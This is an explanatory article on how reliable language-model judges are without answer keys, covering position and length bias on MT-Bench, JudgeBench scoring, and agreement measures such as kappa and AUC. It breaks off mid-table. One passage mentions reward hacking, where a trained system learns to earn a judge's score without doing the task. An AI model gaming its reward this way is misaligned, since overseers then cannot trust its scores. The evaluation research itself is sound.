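# How reliable language-model judges are when they cannot work out the correct answer themselves

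## What a judge has to go on when there is no answer key

A language-model judge is a language model that grades text, usually written by another language model. Developers turned to such judges because chat assistants write long free-form answers that are hard to mark automatically. Human experts can mark them but are slow and expensive. Older metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE mostly count the words that an answer shares with a reference answer, so a good paraphrase scores badly. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, called the practice "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model) and compared several judges with human raters.

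A developer writes a prompt containing the question, the answer to be judged and some instructions. The model replies, and a short program extracts the verdict from the reply. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) sorts verdicts into four types: a score, a yes or no, a choice between two answers, and a pick from a longer list. Without an answer key, the judge can draw only on its training and the prompt to reach its verdict.

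Judges do three jobs. They rank models by comparing two assistants' answers to the same questions, and the assistant that wins more often moves up the leaderboard. They pick which answer to keep when one model writes several, say sixteen, to a single question. They also supply the reward used to train models, which is the number that training pushes a model to increase. For this, developers often train a separate reward model, which usually learns from human preferences to give answers a numerical score.

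An error rate that is tolerable for one use of a judge can be too high for another. When a judge ranks models, errors that affect every model equally partly cancel out. When it chooses answers, what matters is its precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) shows that if a model keeps producing answers until the judge accepts one, the accuracy of the accepted answer approaches the judge's precision. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and the judge accepts 90% of the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it accepts 45 correct and 15 wrong, so precision is 75%, a gain of 25 points. If it also accepted 90% of the wrong answers, precision would be 50% and there would be no gain, even though it still accepted as many correct answers. Errors do more harm in training, because optimisation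 favours answers that exploit the judge's mistakes. *Competence, Not Accuracy* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) warns that using a judge in a training loop can amplify "reward hacking", where the system learns to earn the score without doing the task.

A judge can grade one answer at a time or pick the better of two, which is called pairwise comparison. Zheng and colleagues note that the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models (10 models make 45 pairs, 100 make 4,950), while single grades can miss subtle differences and tend to shift when the judge model changes. Pairwise comparison can also introduce position bias, a preference for an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. The answer the judge picks may still be wrong, because both answers in a pair can be wrong.

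The most important distinction is whether the judge's prompt includes a reference answer, which is a correct or exemplary answer to compare against. Many benchmarks supply one. Without one, the task is called reference-free judging, and the judge has to find its own standard. This is normal in training or when choosing among candidate answers, where nobody yet knows the correct answer.

### Four ways to reach a verdict

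A judge can check an answer to "What is 37 × 48?" by solving the problem itself. It multiplies, gets 1,776, and accepts the candidate answer if the two match. This works for any candidate answer, as long as the judge multiplies correctly. If the judge makes the same mistake that produced the candidate answer (a shared error), it accepts the wrong answer.

A judge can also run quick checks without solving the whole problem. For 37 × 48, the last digits multiply to 56, so the product must end in 6, which rules out 1,778. When divided by nine, 37 leaves a remainder of 1 and 48 a remainder of 3, so the product must leave a remainder of 3, which rules out 1,676. But 1,866 passes both checks and is still wrong, so checks like these can reject an answer but can't confirm one. Similar checks in other subjects include checking the units in a physics answer, running a program on one test case, and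 examining a single step of a proof.

If the prompt for a multiplication problem includes the correct answer, 1,776, the judge only has to compare it with the answer being graded, so its skill at multiplication hardly matters. If the judge has no answer key and cannot work out the answer itself, it can still judge by surface features such as fluency, length, tidy working and a confident tone.

Nobody can derive the answer to "Which numbers came up in the first Mega Millions draw of March 2004?", so a judge can re-solve it only by remembering the result. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) tested models from the GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 families on questions like this, about share prices, basketball scores and Mega Millions results from 2002 to 2024. The models had to state the facts and also accept or reject proposed ones. Neither ability appeared where the public record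 is thin, and for lottery results, the models were not reliable at both in any year. Simple checks barely help, because a judge that rejects answers with a repeated number still faces millions of well-formed wrong ones. A judge with the official result could easily compare the answer against it, but one that has neither the result nor a search tool, and does not remember the draw, can judge only by the answer's surface features.

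Surface features of an answer can carry real information about whether it is correct. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model to pick the correct option in multiple-choice tests without seeing the question. It reached 83% on a two-option version of TruthfulQA and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing among ten options would give 10%. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, built 210 short science answers, each with a known number of required points, and found that sentence count correlated with the true score at 0.63. A preference for longer answers that are no better is called verbosity bias. So a judge that beats guessing has not necessarily examined the content. Surface cues may also become less reliable as models improve. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025),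 in *Variation in Verification*, found that judges have more trouble spotting the errors of strong models than those of weak ones.

Chandak and colleagues tested how much a reference answer helps a judge by having the same model grade with and without one. DeepSeek v3, a large open-weight model, graded a smaller model's answers to difficult problems from the MATH benchmark. The researchers measured its agreement with a rule-based checker using Scott's π, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Agreement was 0.72 without the correct answers and 0.98 with them. A model with 1.7 billion parameters, several hundred times smaller than DeepSeek v3, reached 0.97 when it had the correct answers.

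Comparing an answer with a reference also has limits when a question has several correct answers. If a question asks for any network that contains a loop, the judge can just look for a loop. To match the answer to a reference, the judge would have to decide whether the two are the same network under different labels, which is much harder, and a network that doesn't match may still be correct. A similar problem arises with factual questions that have several good answers. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) reports that judges working only from references give low scores to correct answers that the references omit.

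### Is checking easier than solving?

Checking an answer is often easier than finding one. Multiplying two large primes confirms a factorisation that might take years to find. Zhou and colleagues give this example and another from optimisation, the dual certificate, which is extra information that lets a reader confirm that no better solution exists. The same gap can occur in learning. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) proves that a model can learn to tell correct answers from wrong ones while its chance of producing a correct answer rises by no more than a constant factor. The paper uses the example of a Hamiltonian cycle, a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once. Such a trip is easy to check but hard to find.

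Models can recognise a fact more easily than they can recall it, so "Is Paris the capital of France?" is an easier question for them than "What is the capital of France?" Davidson and colleagues taught eight open models invented facts, such as a made-up cure for a made-up disease, and the models could confirm a fact before they could state it. A judge may therefore be able to use knowledge that is too weak for it to produce the answer itself. What a model recognises can be out of date, though. When the researchers retrained the models on a changed answer, the models stated the new answer but kept confirming the old one as well.

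Some of the evidence that checking is easy is weaker than it looks. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of very difficult open-ended mathematics, compares the share of solution steps that a model gets right with the share of those same steps that it later grades correctly. The second figure is consistently higher. But a judge that approved every step without reading it would match the first figure, since it would be right on every correct step. A higher score shows only that the model rejects more incorrect steps than correct ones, which is a fairly low standard. Any direct comparison of judging with solving has the same problem, because a coin flip gets half of all yes/no verdicts right and almost no free-form answers.

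The opposite expectation is that a judge cannot grade much better than it can solve. Chen and colleagues argue that "to grade, one must first be able to answer," because a judge with no outside source of truth can only work out its own answer and see whether the candidate's agrees. They give a formula linking grading to solving. It covers only questions with a single right answer, and it excludes cases where a rubric (a list of criteria), outside evidence or an easy check gives the judge another basis for grading.

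Lu and colleagues tested 37 models on nine benchmarks and found that better solvers were generally more accurate judges. Zhou and colleagues tested 15 models and found this link clearest on problems of medium difficulty. Extra solving ability made little difference on easy problems, and its benefit was limited on hard ones.

Cases where a judge can check an answer without solving the problem are compatible with cases where it must solve the problem first, because they involve different questions. A judge can fully check a factorisation without finding the factors itself. It can only partly check the answer to the multiplication question without solving it, and it has almost no way to check the answer to the lottery question. Lu and colleagues found that filtering answers through a judge helped most on mathematical and logical tasks and less on factual recall. That fits this account, although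 they measured the gain and not how each judge reached its verdicts.

### Accuracy, agreement, kappa and AUC

Accuracy, the share of verdicts that match a known answer, doesn't show whether a judge is too lenient or too strict, so careful studies report the two kinds of error separately. In Zhu's experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, checked each science answer against a list of ten points. It was wrong on 4.72% of its verdicts, but it credited 10.4% of the points that were missing and rejected only 0.1% of those that were present. This leniency would matter a great deal to someone using the judge to filter answers.

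Agreement is how often two raters, one of them usually human, give the same verdict. Its chance level, the score a rater would get without using the relevant content, depends on which verdicts are allowed. Two raters who choose at random between two answers agree 50% of the time, or 33% if they can also declare a tie. For poems and other matters of taste, agreement with humans may be the only measure available. For a mathematics problem, it is a substitute for accuracy, and a poor one if the humans cannot solve the problem either.

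Agreement among several judges can also rise without any gain in accuracy. Two judges who are each right on 80% of yes/no questions agree 68% of the time if their errors are independent, and 100% of the time if they always err together. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of pairs of judges in a group of ten. They found stronger dependence among the most accurate judges, including judges from different companies.

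Raw agreement also flatters raters when one label dominates. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement that chance would produce, given how often each rater uses each label, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Suppose two raters each mark 90 of 100 answers as correct and 10 as incorrect. By chance, they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the answers. If they actually agree on 88%, kappa is (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.33. Kappa is this low because only four answers are marked as incorrect by both raters, and chance alone would give one.

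*Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) reports an average kappa of 0.118 between language-model raters, despite high raw agreement in a category where one label dominated. Human raters do not reach a kappa of 1 either, so their agreement with each other is a useful comparison. In *DeepSurvey* (2026), a study of automatically written literature surveys, kappa was 0.65 between a judge and human experts and 0.70 between the experts themselves.

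Kappa still depends on the mix of right and wrong answers. A judge that correctly classifies 90% of right answers and 90% of wrong ones has a kappa, measured against the truth, of 0.80 when half the answers are right and 0.59 when nine in ten are. Statistics that use no known answers can be more misleading. Zhu computed one that measures how consistently the points on a checklist rank the answers, and got 0.5223 from the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 from perfect ones. The value therefore reflected the test rather than the judge's reliability.

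For judges that give scores, many studies report discriminability, or AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that the judge scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one, with ties counting as half. If three correct answers score 9, 7 and 7 and two wrong ones score 7 and 4, the correct answer wins four of the six pairs and ties two, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Chance is 0.5, and a lower value means that wrong answers tend to score higher. Unlike accuracy, AUC needs no pass mark, and the share of correct answers does not in itself change it. But AUC can mislead when the pairs mix different questions. A judge that gave high scores to easy questions and low scores to hard ones, without reading the answers, would have an AUC above 0.5, because easy questions get more correct answers. Chen and colleagues therefore prefer to compare only answers to the same question, where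 the data allow it.

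## The MT-Bench experiments: answer order, answer length and wrong mathematics

Most research on language-model judges builds on experiments that Zheng and colleagues published in 2023. The judges they tested (GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1) are now several generations old, so the scores are out of date, but researchers still use the experiments' methods.

The team wrote MT-Bench (short for "multi-turn benchmark"), a set of 80 questions with ten in each of eight categories: writing, roleplay, extracting information, reasoning, mathematics, coding, science and the humanities. Each question has a follow-up. For example, after writing a travel blog post about Hawaii, a model must rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. Six models answered the questions, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared pairs of answers and cast about 3,000 votes. The language-model judges compared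 the same answers. The team also used 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and choose the better reply.

On the opening questions, GPT-4 agreed with a human voter 66% of the time when ties counted, and two humans agreed with each other 63% of the time (chance is 33%). Without ties, GPT-4 agreed with a human 85% of the time, and two humans agreed 81% of the time (chance is 50%). On Chatbot Arena, GPT-4 agreed with visitors 64% of the time with ties and 87% without.

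The figures without ties leave out many of the hard cases. Zheng and colleagues counted a verdict as a tie if it changed when they swapped the two answers, so dropping ties also dropped every pair on which GPT-4's verdict depended on the order. In all, dropping ties removed 36% of the comparisons between GPT-4 and humans.

A judge also doesn't have to be better than a person to agree with people more often than they agree with each other. Suppose three people vote A, A and B. Only one of the three pairs of voters agrees, but a judge that votes A agrees with two of the three people. By the paper's calculation, a judge that always sided with the majority would have agreed with individual voters 81% of the time with ties included and 90% with ties excluded, and GPT-4 fell short of both figures.

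The voters could also be wrong. When a voter disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers showed them its explanation. Voters called the explanation reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. The explanations may have included points the voters had missed, or they may just have been persuasive.

### Swapping and padding the answers

To measure position bias, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each opening question twice, producing 80 pairs of similar answers. Each judge saw every pair in both orders. A biased judge picks the answer in the same position both times, instead of keeping its verdict when the order changes.

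The test for verbosity bias used 23 answers that contained a numbered list. GPT-4 rephrased the list items without adding any information, and the rephrased items went in front of the originals, so a list of five became a list of ten. A judge failed if it preferred the padded answer. In one example, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 both chose the longer answer and praised its detail, although the padding was labelled "rephrased".

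| Judge | Same verdict in both orders | Favoured the first answer | Favoured the second answer | Preferred the padded answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude-v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% | 91.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% | 8.7% |

The padding test used only 23 answers, so a failure rate of 91.3% means 21 failures and 8.7% means two. GPT-4 failed this test far less often than the other two judges, but it still changed its verdict on about a third of the pairs when the researchers swapped the order of the answers. Some of Claude-v1's bias came from the assistants' names in the prompt. When the researchers changed those names, its consistency rose to 56.2%, and its remaining bias mostly favoured the second answer.

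Warning a judge against position bias made little difference. GPT-4's consistency was 65% with the standard prompt, which included the warning, and 62.5% with a shorter prompt that left it out. Adding three examples of good judgements raised its consistency to 77.5%. The same examples made GPT-3.5 slightly more consistent, but it switched from favouring the first answer to favouring the second.

### Accepting wrong mathematics

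For the mathematics test, GPT-4 compared answers from two weak models, LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B, to ten questions. It judged each pair in both orders, which gave 20 verdicts. A verdict was a failure if GPT-4 called an incorrect answer correct. GPT-4 failed 14 times with the standard prompt, six times with instructions to solve the problem step by step before grading, and three times with a reference answer in the prompt.

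One question asked for the total cost of five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45, which is $280. One model answered $295. GPT-4 correctly worked out the subtotals, $100, $90 and $90, but added them up to $295 and marked the model's answer correct. When the researchers asked GPT-4 the same question on its own, it answered $280.

GPT-4 itself had written the reference answers for this test earlier, without seeing the other models' answers. With these references, its failures fell from 14 to three, so it must have been able to solve most of the problems it had graded wrongly.

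Solving the problem first helped less when the candidate answers were already in the prompt. One question was how many integers satisfy |x + 5| < 10. The correct answer is 19, which one of the two models being judged gave. GPT-4 also got 19 when it was asked the question separately. But when it was told to solve the problem before judging the two answers, it copied the other model's working, including the mistake, arrived at 20 and rejected the correct answer.

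A judge can therefore accept a wrong answer that it would not have produced itself, because reading the answer leads it into the mistake. This is different from a shared error, which the judge would have made anyway. However, the test used only one judge and ten questions, and the paper gives examples of questions GPT-4 could solve alone but doesn't report how many of the ten it could solve.

### Order matters most when answers are close

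GPT-4's consistency rose as the gap in ability between the competing models widened. It gave the same verdict in both answer orders 65% of the time when both answers came from GPT-3.5, 67.5% when GPT-3.5 faced Claude-v1, 73.8% when it faced Vicuna-13B, and 98.8% when it faced LLaMA-13B, by far the weakest opponent. The gap between GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-13B also shows on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test that needs no judge, where they scored 70.0 and 47.0 respectively.

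Consistency also varied by subject. Verdicts stayed the same after the swap 86% of the time in mathematics and coding, but only 42% in writing and 36% in the humanities. Consistent verdicts aren't necessarily correct, though. Zheng and colleagues note that judges were more confident about mathematics and coding even though they were often wrong.

A much larger study points the same way, with a complication. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, tested 15 judges on MT-Bench and on DevBench, a set of software development tasks. Judges were more consistent when one model was clearly better than the other. But the researchers measured the gap between models from the judges' own verdicts, and they counted every reversed verdict as half a win for each side. If $w$ is the share of consistent wins for a model and $l$ the share of consistent losses, the gap is the distance between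 its win rate and one half:

$$\left|\,w + \frac{1-w-l}{2} - \frac{1}{2}\,\right| = \frac{|w-l|}{2} \le \frac{w+l}{2}.$$

The gap can therefore never exceed half the share of consistent verdicts. For example, a gap of 0.4 is possible only if at least 80% of verdicts stay the same when the answer order is swapped. Part of the link between consistency and the gap is thus built into the measure, but not all of it. Two evenly matched models could each win half of a set of perfectly consistent verdicts, yet in practice consistency was lower when models were close.

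Shi and colleagues also ruled out random variation as the main cause. The best judges gave the same verdict more than 95% of the time when the researchers repeated the same prompt, but on MT-Bench even Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both answer orders only 82% of the time. This rate depends on the answers as well as the judge. GPT-4's 82% is well above the 65% that Zheng and colleagues measured, probably because many of the pairs in Shi and colleagues' study were easier to tell apart.

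### Position bias in newer judges

Reversed verdicts are still common, especially in small models. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) swapped the order of the answers in 1,120 pairs. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave inconsistent verdicts in 25.3% of cases, Qwen3-4B in 44.4% and the older Llama 3 8B in 76.2%.

The favoured position also varies, even for the same judge. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini preferred the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used pairs of summaries, order affected 329 of the same model's comparisons, and it favoured the second summary in 273 of them. Order affected 908 of Claude Haiku 4.5's comparisons, and it favoured the second summary in 794 and the first in one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had only 142 such comparisons and favoured the second summary much less strongly. A developer therefore can't correct for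 position bias by subtracting a fixed amount from the first answer's score.

Order can affect scores even when a judge grades answers one at a time. A judge that grades with a rubric often has to pick from a list of possible scores. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that the order of that list affected the scores of six judges across four datasets.

Position bias appears when answers are close but different, so a test with identical answers does not show that it has gone. The strongest claim that it has gone comes from Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges* (a different paper from the one by Shi and colleagues). He tested five models from 2024 and 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, and called their position bias "negligible". But his test used two identical answers, and Zheng and colleagues report that the 2023 judges always declared a tie in that case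 too.

Soumik's other results show that answer order still mattered. He ran the judges on 400 real MT-Bench pairs, first in one order and then in both, and recorded a tie whenever the two verdicts disagreed. Ties rose from 3% to 14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4% to 21% for GPT-4o. He did the same with LLMBar, a benchmark in which one answer is clearly better and the other only looks attractive. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 73.4% to 62.3%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 83.5% to 76.0%.

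Soumik concludes that swapping harms accuracy on such tests because it discards correct verdicts. But those verdicts were correct in only one of the two orders, so the original scores were partly luck. Two-order scoring is meant to remove that luck by counting a verdict as right only if it is right in both orders. When ranking models, swapping or randomising the order keeps either model from gaining an unfair advantage, but it can't show which answer is better when the judge's verdict changes with the order.

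### Length, and how leaderboards correct for it

Newer judges differ more on length than the 2023 results might suggest. Soumik built 50 pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other, on average 2.8 times as long, with no new facts. Each judge's score was the share of pairs in which it preferred the longer answer minus the share in which it preferred the shorter one. Llama 3.3 70B scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40 and Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.24, so all three preferred the longer answers. GPT-4o was almost neutral at −0.04, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter answers at −0.12.

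He also cut 25 thorough answers to about 40% of their length. Each of the five judges preferred the full version in at least 88% of these pairs, so they could recognise a more complete answer even if some also rewarded padding.

Improving a judge in one respect can make it worse in another. Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with humans on MT-Bench rose from 58.0% to 69.5% when Soumik asked for step-by-step reasoning and scores on five criteria, and ran each pair of answers in both orders. But its length score also moved from −0.12 to +0.14, and GPT-4o's moved from −0.04 to +0.28.

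Length probably matters less when one answer is clearly wrong, but the evidence is indirect because none of these experiments varies length and correctness separately. On LLMBar, where one answer is always better, more accurate judges were harder to sway with padding. But when both answers are equally correct, judges can choose based on surface features. Soumik compared answers with the same content in plain prose and in markdown with headings and lists. On the mathematics questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 chose the markdown version every time.

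Some automatic leaderboards correct for length after the judging is finished. The best-known method is the length-controlled win rate, which Dubois and colleagues introduced in 2024 for AlpacaEval, a leaderboard that compares each model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. It fits a statistical model to the verdicts. Leaving out a term for the difficulty of each question, the formula is

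$$P(\text{win}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s + b d)}},$$

where $s$ is the model's advantage over the baseline, $d$ is the scaled difference in length between the two answers, and $b$ is the effect of length on the verdict. The leaderboard estimates $s$ and $b$ from the verdicts, then sets $d$ to zero to predict how often the model would win if the answers were equally long. Suppose $s$ is 0.22 and $b$ is 0.4. When the model's answer is one unit longer, it wins 65% of the time. With the length difference removed, it wins 55%.

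The formula accounts for an answer's length but not its content. One model might write 200 more words by repeating itself and another by including a step that the baseline left out. If the judge prefers the longer answer in both cases, the correction treats both preferences as effects of length, so it can penalise a model for being thorough. With Soumik's shortened answers, for example, the judges were right to prefer the longer version. The correction also applies only to overall win rates, so it doesn't help a developer decide whether a particular long answer deserved to win.

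### Have stronger models removed these biases?

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) test this claim most directly in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, an audit of four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of the MiniMax M2 model. On LLMBar, the smallest Qwen3 changed 32.0% of its verdicts when the answers swapped places, while the MiniMax models changed between 11.7% and 14.7%. The researchers measured verbosity bias by adding a harmless block of padding, and it fell from 54.7% to about 13%.

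Among the eight judges, the more accurate ones tended to reverse their verdicts less often (correlation −0.957). Some of this link is automatic, because a judge that reverses its verdict on a pair with one correct answer must be wrong one of the two times. Even so, the results support the view that more capable judges are less biased.

These results don't show that the biases have disappeared, or that every upgrade reduces them. MiniMax-M2.7, the newest of the four releases, changed 14.7% of its verdicts, the highest rate in its series. Accuracy gains were uneven too. Moving from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters raised Qwen3's accuracy on LLMBar from 46.3% to 61.7%. But on PandaLM, another set of answer pairs labelled by humans, the largest Qwen3 scored slightly lower than the smallest, at 76.9% against 77.9%. No MiniMax release made a statistically significant gain over the previous one on any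 of the three datasets of answer pairs.

Asking the same judge several times didn't solve the problem either. With a majority vote over five runs, the smallest Qwen3 improved only from 46.3% to 48.2% on LLMBar, because it kept making the same mistakes. Debates between two judges produced gains of up to 31.7 percentage points. But the software recorded a vote for answer A whenever it couldn't read a judge's first verdict. Yang and colleagues didn't keep the records needed to tell how often this happened, so they don't credit the gains to the debate itself.

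Results for newer models from other developers are also mixed. In *BayesJudge*, DeepSeek-V4-Flash showed almost no position bias, but Claude Haiku 4.5 showed far more than the older GPT-4o-mini. None of these studies tested the most capable models available in late 2026, which may do better. Those models may also have to judge harder comparisons than the ones in LLMBar, because leaderboards often compare leading models whose answers are close in quality, and answer order has the most influence when answers are close.

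## JudgeBench: choosing between a correct and a subtly wrong answer

MT-Bench compared judges with human voters, who are least reliable on questions they cannot answer themselves. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) instead used questions with known answers. Each of its 350 pairs has one correct and one incorrect answer, and the judge has to pick the correct one without seeing the answer key.

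The 154 knowledge pairs come from MMLU-Pro, a set of university-level multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects, with up to ten options each. LiveBench, a regularly updated test, supplied 98 reasoning pairs, mostly logic puzzles, and 56 mathematics pairs from competition problems. The 42 coding pairs come from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems.

To make the knowledge pairs, the team drew 100 questions at random from each subject. GPT-4o, a leading general-purpose model at the time, answered each of the 1,400 questions five times, and a program compared every answer with the key. The team discarded every question that GPT-4o always got right or always got wrong, which left 347. From these they kept 11 per subject and paired one correct answer with one incorrect answer to each question. They built the other categories in much the same way.

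Formatting mistakes could have put correct answers labelled as wrong into some pairs. GPT-4o had to end each multiple-choice answer by repeating its chosen letter five times, as in "IIIII". On one anatomy question it chose the correct option but wrote "IIIIi", so the program marked the answer wrong. A judge could have rejected that answer for its untidy ending without knowing any anatomy. The team therefore also had GPT-4o-mini check the answers against the key, and dropped any answer on which the two checks disagreed.

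### Why one model wrote both answers

The same model wrote both answers in each pair, so they have much the same style, and a judge can't favour its own answer over another model's. If one model had written the correct answers and another the incorrect ones, a judge could have done well just by preferring the first model's style. Length doesn't help a judge either, since correct answers average 562 tokens (words or pieces of words) and incorrect ones 561. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026), which reran the benchmark with newer judges, found that the correct answer was the longer one in half of the 181 pairs whose answers differ noticeably in length.

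The selection is unfair to GPT-4o, because the benchmark includes only questions that GPT-4o got wrong at least once in a handful of attempts. Other models may find some of these questions easy, since they weren't chosen for those models' mistakes. GPT-4o's score as a judge is therefore lower than it would be on an ordinary sample of hard questions.

"Correct" here also means only that the final answer matches the key. The prompt told GPT-4o to guess if it couldn't work out the answer, so some correct answers may be lucky guesses. Li and colleagues describe a question about how far a parachutist falls before reaching 95% of her top speed, where the correct option is 345 metres. In one response GPT-4o picks that option after a flawed derivation, and in the other it arrives at 270 metres. A judge that marked the working strictly would find fault with both.

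### What a guesser would score

Tan and colleagues used the two-order scoring that lowered the scores of Soumik's judges, but they also gave a judge credit for picking the correct answer in one order and declaring a tie in the other. Two ties earned no credit.

For a judge that never declares a tie, the score follows from two quantities. Let $a$ be its accuracy averaged over the two orders and $r$ the share of pairs on which its choice changes with the order. On those pairs, one of the two verdicts is always correct, which adds $r/2$ to the average accuracy but earns no credit. So

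$$\text{two-order score} = a - \frac{r}{2}.$$

A judge that ignores the content has an average accuracy of 50%, but its two-order score depends on how it guesses:

- If it flips a coin for every verdict, it changes its choice on half the pairs and scores 25%.
- If it always picks the first answer, it changes its choice on every pair and scores 0%.
- If it picks by some irrelevant feature of the text, such as the number of commas, it makes the same choice in both orders and scores 50%.

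When ties are allowed, a judge that picks at random among "first", "second" and "tie" scores 33%, because a correct pick in one order and a tie in the other still earn credit.

Some real judges come close to these extremes. With a plain prompt, Mistral-7B, a small open model, picked the first answer in 624 of 700 verdicts and scored 7.4%. With a prompt that allowed ties, it declared 618 ties and scored 6.6%.

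A judge can therefore score near 50% and still do much better than guessing. Skywork's 8-billion-parameter judge scored 53.4%, changed its choice with the order of the answers on 18.9% of the pairs, and was wrong in both orders on only 27.7%. When its choice was stable, it was right almost twice as often as it was wrong. Tan and colleagues describe GPT-4o's 50.9% with a plain prompt as no better than random guessing. That would be true only if GPT-4o's choice never changed with the order, and they don't report how often it did.

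The scoring also complicates comparisons with reward models, which score each answer separately, so order cannot affect them. Skywork trained a reward model from Llama 3.1 8B that scored 62.3%, while Llama 3.1 8B itself, prompted as a judge, scored 40.9%. Tan and colleagues take this as a sign that training a specialised checker works. That may be right, but some of the 21-point difference could come from Llama losing credit whenever it changed its choice after the answers were reordered. On coding, four of the five reward models they tested scored exactly 50%, the score a reward model would be expected to get by guessing.

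The categories are also small. The standard error of a score $p$ on $n$ pairs is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. At a score of 50%, that is about 8 points for coding, 7 for mathematics, 5 for reasoning and 4 for knowledge. A coding score of 60% is compatible with a true rate between about 45% and 75%. As a check, Tan and colleagues expanded the knowledge set from 154 to 770 pairs and retested six models. The ranking stayed the same, but scores moved by up to 4.3 points.

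### From GPT-4o to o3-mini

With the plain prompt, GPT-4o had to name the better answer without explaining its choice, and scored 50.9%. Tan and colleagues then used a prompt from Arena-Hard, an automatic leaderboard, which tells the judge to write its own answer to the question before comparing the other two. GPT-4o's score rose to 56.6%, or 20 more pairs judged correctly. Answering first may not account for the whole gain, since the Arena-Hard prompt also let the judge explain its verdict and declare ties.

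Two copies of GPT-4o, debating in a system called ChatEval, scored 34.0%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.3%, the highest of the general-purpose models without extended reasoning.

Reasoning models, which produce a long chain of intermediate work before they reply, did much better. The best was OpenAI's o3-mini, released in January 2025. It has three settings for how much reasoning it does, so the same model can be compared with itself:

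| Category | Pairs | Low | Medium | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge | 154 | 63.0% | 62.3% | 67.5% |
| Reasoning | 98 | 69.4% | 86.7% | 89.8% |
| Mathematics | 56 | 83.9% | 85.7% | 87.5% |
| Coding | 42 | 83.3% | 92.9% | 100.0% |
| All | 350 | 70.6% | 76.6% | 80.9% |

Raising o3-mini's reasoning effort from low to high added 20 correct verdicts on the 98 reasoning pairs and seven on the 42 coding pairs, but only seven on the 154 knowledge pairs. This pattern would be expected if extra reasoning helps a judge derive answers but not recall facts. Mathematics fits less well because it gained only two correct verdicts, but o3-mini already scored 84% there at the low setting, so it had less room to improve. The perfect coding score may also overstate o3-mini's accuracy, because a judge with a true accuracy of 93% would get all 42 pairs right about one time in 20.

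DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, shows a similar pattern compared with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It scored 82.7% on reasoning against Claude's 66.3%, and 92.9% on coding against 64.3%, but was slightly behind on knowledge, at 59.1% against 62.3%.

Li and colleagues made a more extreme comparison on the same 350 pairs. They tested JEV, a commercial service that returns a verdict and a probability without writing any text, against GPT-6 Astra, a reasoning model. Each judge saw each pair of answers in only one order. JEV trailed by 28 points on logic puzzles and 21 on coding, but by only 7 each on knowledge and mathematics. Reasoning may not explain the whole difference, because the two are different models and JEV's design is not public. Still, the gaps were large and small in the same categories as for o3-mini.

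Reasoning may not help small judges grade easier mathematics. *SLMJury* (2026) compared quick verdicts of about ten tokens with verdicts reached after reasoning. With reasoning, Qwen3-4B gained between 5 and 23 points on general tasks but lost between 1 and 6 on mathematics. Qwen2.5-3B fell from 91.3% to 79.5% on problems from the MATH benchmark. These judges graded solutions written by other models instead of picking from matched pairs, so a lenient judge could do well wherever most of the solutions were correct. Some of the drop may therefore have occurred because reasoning made the judges less lenient.

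### Solving compared with judging

Tan and colleagues also asked four models to answer the benchmark's questions themselves. Each cell below gives the share of questions the model solved, followed by its two-order score as a judge:

| Model | Knowledge | Reasoning | Mathematics | Coding | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 48.7 / 50.7 | 53.1 / 54.1 | 58.9 / 75.0 | 73.8 / 59.5 | 54.6 / 56.6 |
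| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 61.0 / 62.3 | 62.2 / 66.3 | 60.7 / 66.1 | 88.1 / 64.3 | 64.6 / 64.3 |
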